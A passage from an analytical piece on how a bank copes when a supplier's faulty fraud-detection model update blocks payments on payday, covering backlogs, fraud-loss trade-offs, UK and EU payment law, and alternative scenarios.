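If staff take the cases in order, the longest wait is about 66 minutes, and about 1,800 payments wait more than an hour. The bank stays within both limits of its impact tolerance. If nobody had disconnected the model, the bank would have exceeded the 5,000-payment limit before half past ten.

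The manager also has to deal with the 12,000 payments that the faulty model let through, because the update may have made it miss fraud too. The fixed rules flag 120 of them. A separate team investigates these at once and asks the receiving banks to hold any money that looks stolen.

Using the rules for the rest of the day lets more fraud through. Suppose 0.2% of the 315,000 payments sent between 09:15 and 17:00 are fraudulent, averaging £150. If the rules catch 60% of those 630 frauds and a working model would have caught 80%, the bank lets through an extra £18,900 of fraud. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid reconnecting a hastily repaired model on the busiest day of the month.

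The bank can't use the UK's four-day power just to clear its backlog, because the power requires reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A score from a model the bank knows is faulty is unlikely to provide those grounds, and a shortage of reviewers doesn't. Unless staff find other grounds, the normal deadline applies.

At the Irish bank, the same fault would create no backlog, because the bank would refuse the payments within seconds. Customers would have to send them again, and some wouldn't notice until a landlord complained about unpaid rent. The bank can't fix the failure by itself, so it should message everyone affected as soon as the rules take over.

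Disconnecting the model automatically at 09:02 would have reduced the number of blocked payments from 3,000 to about 400. But a trigger based only on the number of holds might also disconnect the model during a real attack. This would be less likely if the trigger also required the model's decisions to differ sharply from those of the fixed rules. The cheapest protection would be a contract that bans updates on paydays, or requires the supplier to test each update on 1% of payments first.

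### Changing one fact at a time

**No manual team is left.** The bank would break its four-hour limit at 13:00, and 3,510 payments would be waiting by 17:00 with nobody to decide on them. Because no person could approve exceptions, fixed rules would have to release small payments after the customer confirmed them in the app, and refuse the rest. The UK service would work much like the Irish one. The bank would also have to stop offering payments above £100,000, because nobody could approve them. The repair agent could still resend unchanged payments after a refusal, but the bank would return the money in the harder cases. Losing its staff gives the bank a reason to reduce the AI's authority, although cost-cutting will push it to expand that authority.

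**The AI steps share a supplier.** Suppose the same supplier's AI also writes the reviewers' case summaries, and the manager has to switch that off too. People then approve exceptions without AI, and each case takes six minutes instead of four, so the full team can clear only 400 cases an hour. At noon, 1,090 cases are waiting, and a new one has to wait about two and three-quarter hours. If few payments arrive after five, the team finishes at about half past six. About 3,300 payments wait more than an hour, which is still within the tolerance but with much less to spare.

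If the fixed rules also ran on the supplier's computers, disconnecting the supplier would hold every payment, and the bank would break its 5,000-payment limit before 10:20. In that case, the fraud model shouldn't have authority over live payments until the bank has moved the rules elsewhere.

**The bank can no longer recover payments.** Suppose the model misses four frauds a day between £10,000 and £100,000, averaging £25,000 each. The bank normally recovers 60% of the money, so it loses £40,000 a day. Without any recoveries it would lose £100,000, which is more than the £50,000 it has decided it can bear. Recovery is already uncertain. Tazapay, a payments company, says in its documentation that banks can ask for an instant euro payment back only because of duplication, a technical error or fraud, and that Faster Payments sets no deadline for replying to a request.

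The bank would therefore lower the AI's limit from £100,000 to £10,000 and have a person approve payments between those amounts. If there are 3,000 of these a day and each takes four minutes, approving them would take 200 hours a day, or 31 people. Two assignments stay the same, because large payments already have two approvers and the repair agent already resends only payments that another bank has refused.

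### What the bank still has to judge

The bank has to choose the tolerance before it can use the method to test a design. A wait of 66 minutes hardly matters for a gas bill, but it could ruin a house purchase due at noon. Under limits of four hours and 5,000 payments, both delays count the same. The bank could set a tighter limit for urgent payments, but someone would still have to decide which customers' payments are urgent.

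It must also decide how much fraud to accept to avoid delaying genuine customers. The payday calculation puts the extra fraud at £18,900 but doesn't show how many people should wait an hour to prevent it, and customers, shareholders and supervisors may disagree about that.

The law leaves some decisions open too. UK law requires "reasonable grounds" for a delay but doesn't specify whether a high score from a sound model is enough. The agreed EU text rules out suspicion based only on unusual behaviour but doesn't specify how much more evidence a bank needs. Lawyers can advise on both questions, and courts may eventually settle them.

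The hardest judgement may come when the bank reaches a customer who insists on paying someone the reviewer believes is a fraudster. Refusing the payment might save the customer's pension, or it might stop an adult making a lawful choice about their own money. The reviewer has four days to find out more, but the customer may still insist afterwards.

A bank might decide that instant payments are too risky with the controls it can afford. A UK bank could then hold more payments until the next business day. The Irish bank can't withdraw instant payments, because the Instant Payments Regulation requires a bank that offers ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too. It has to find controls that work within ten seconds or accept more refusals and fraud.
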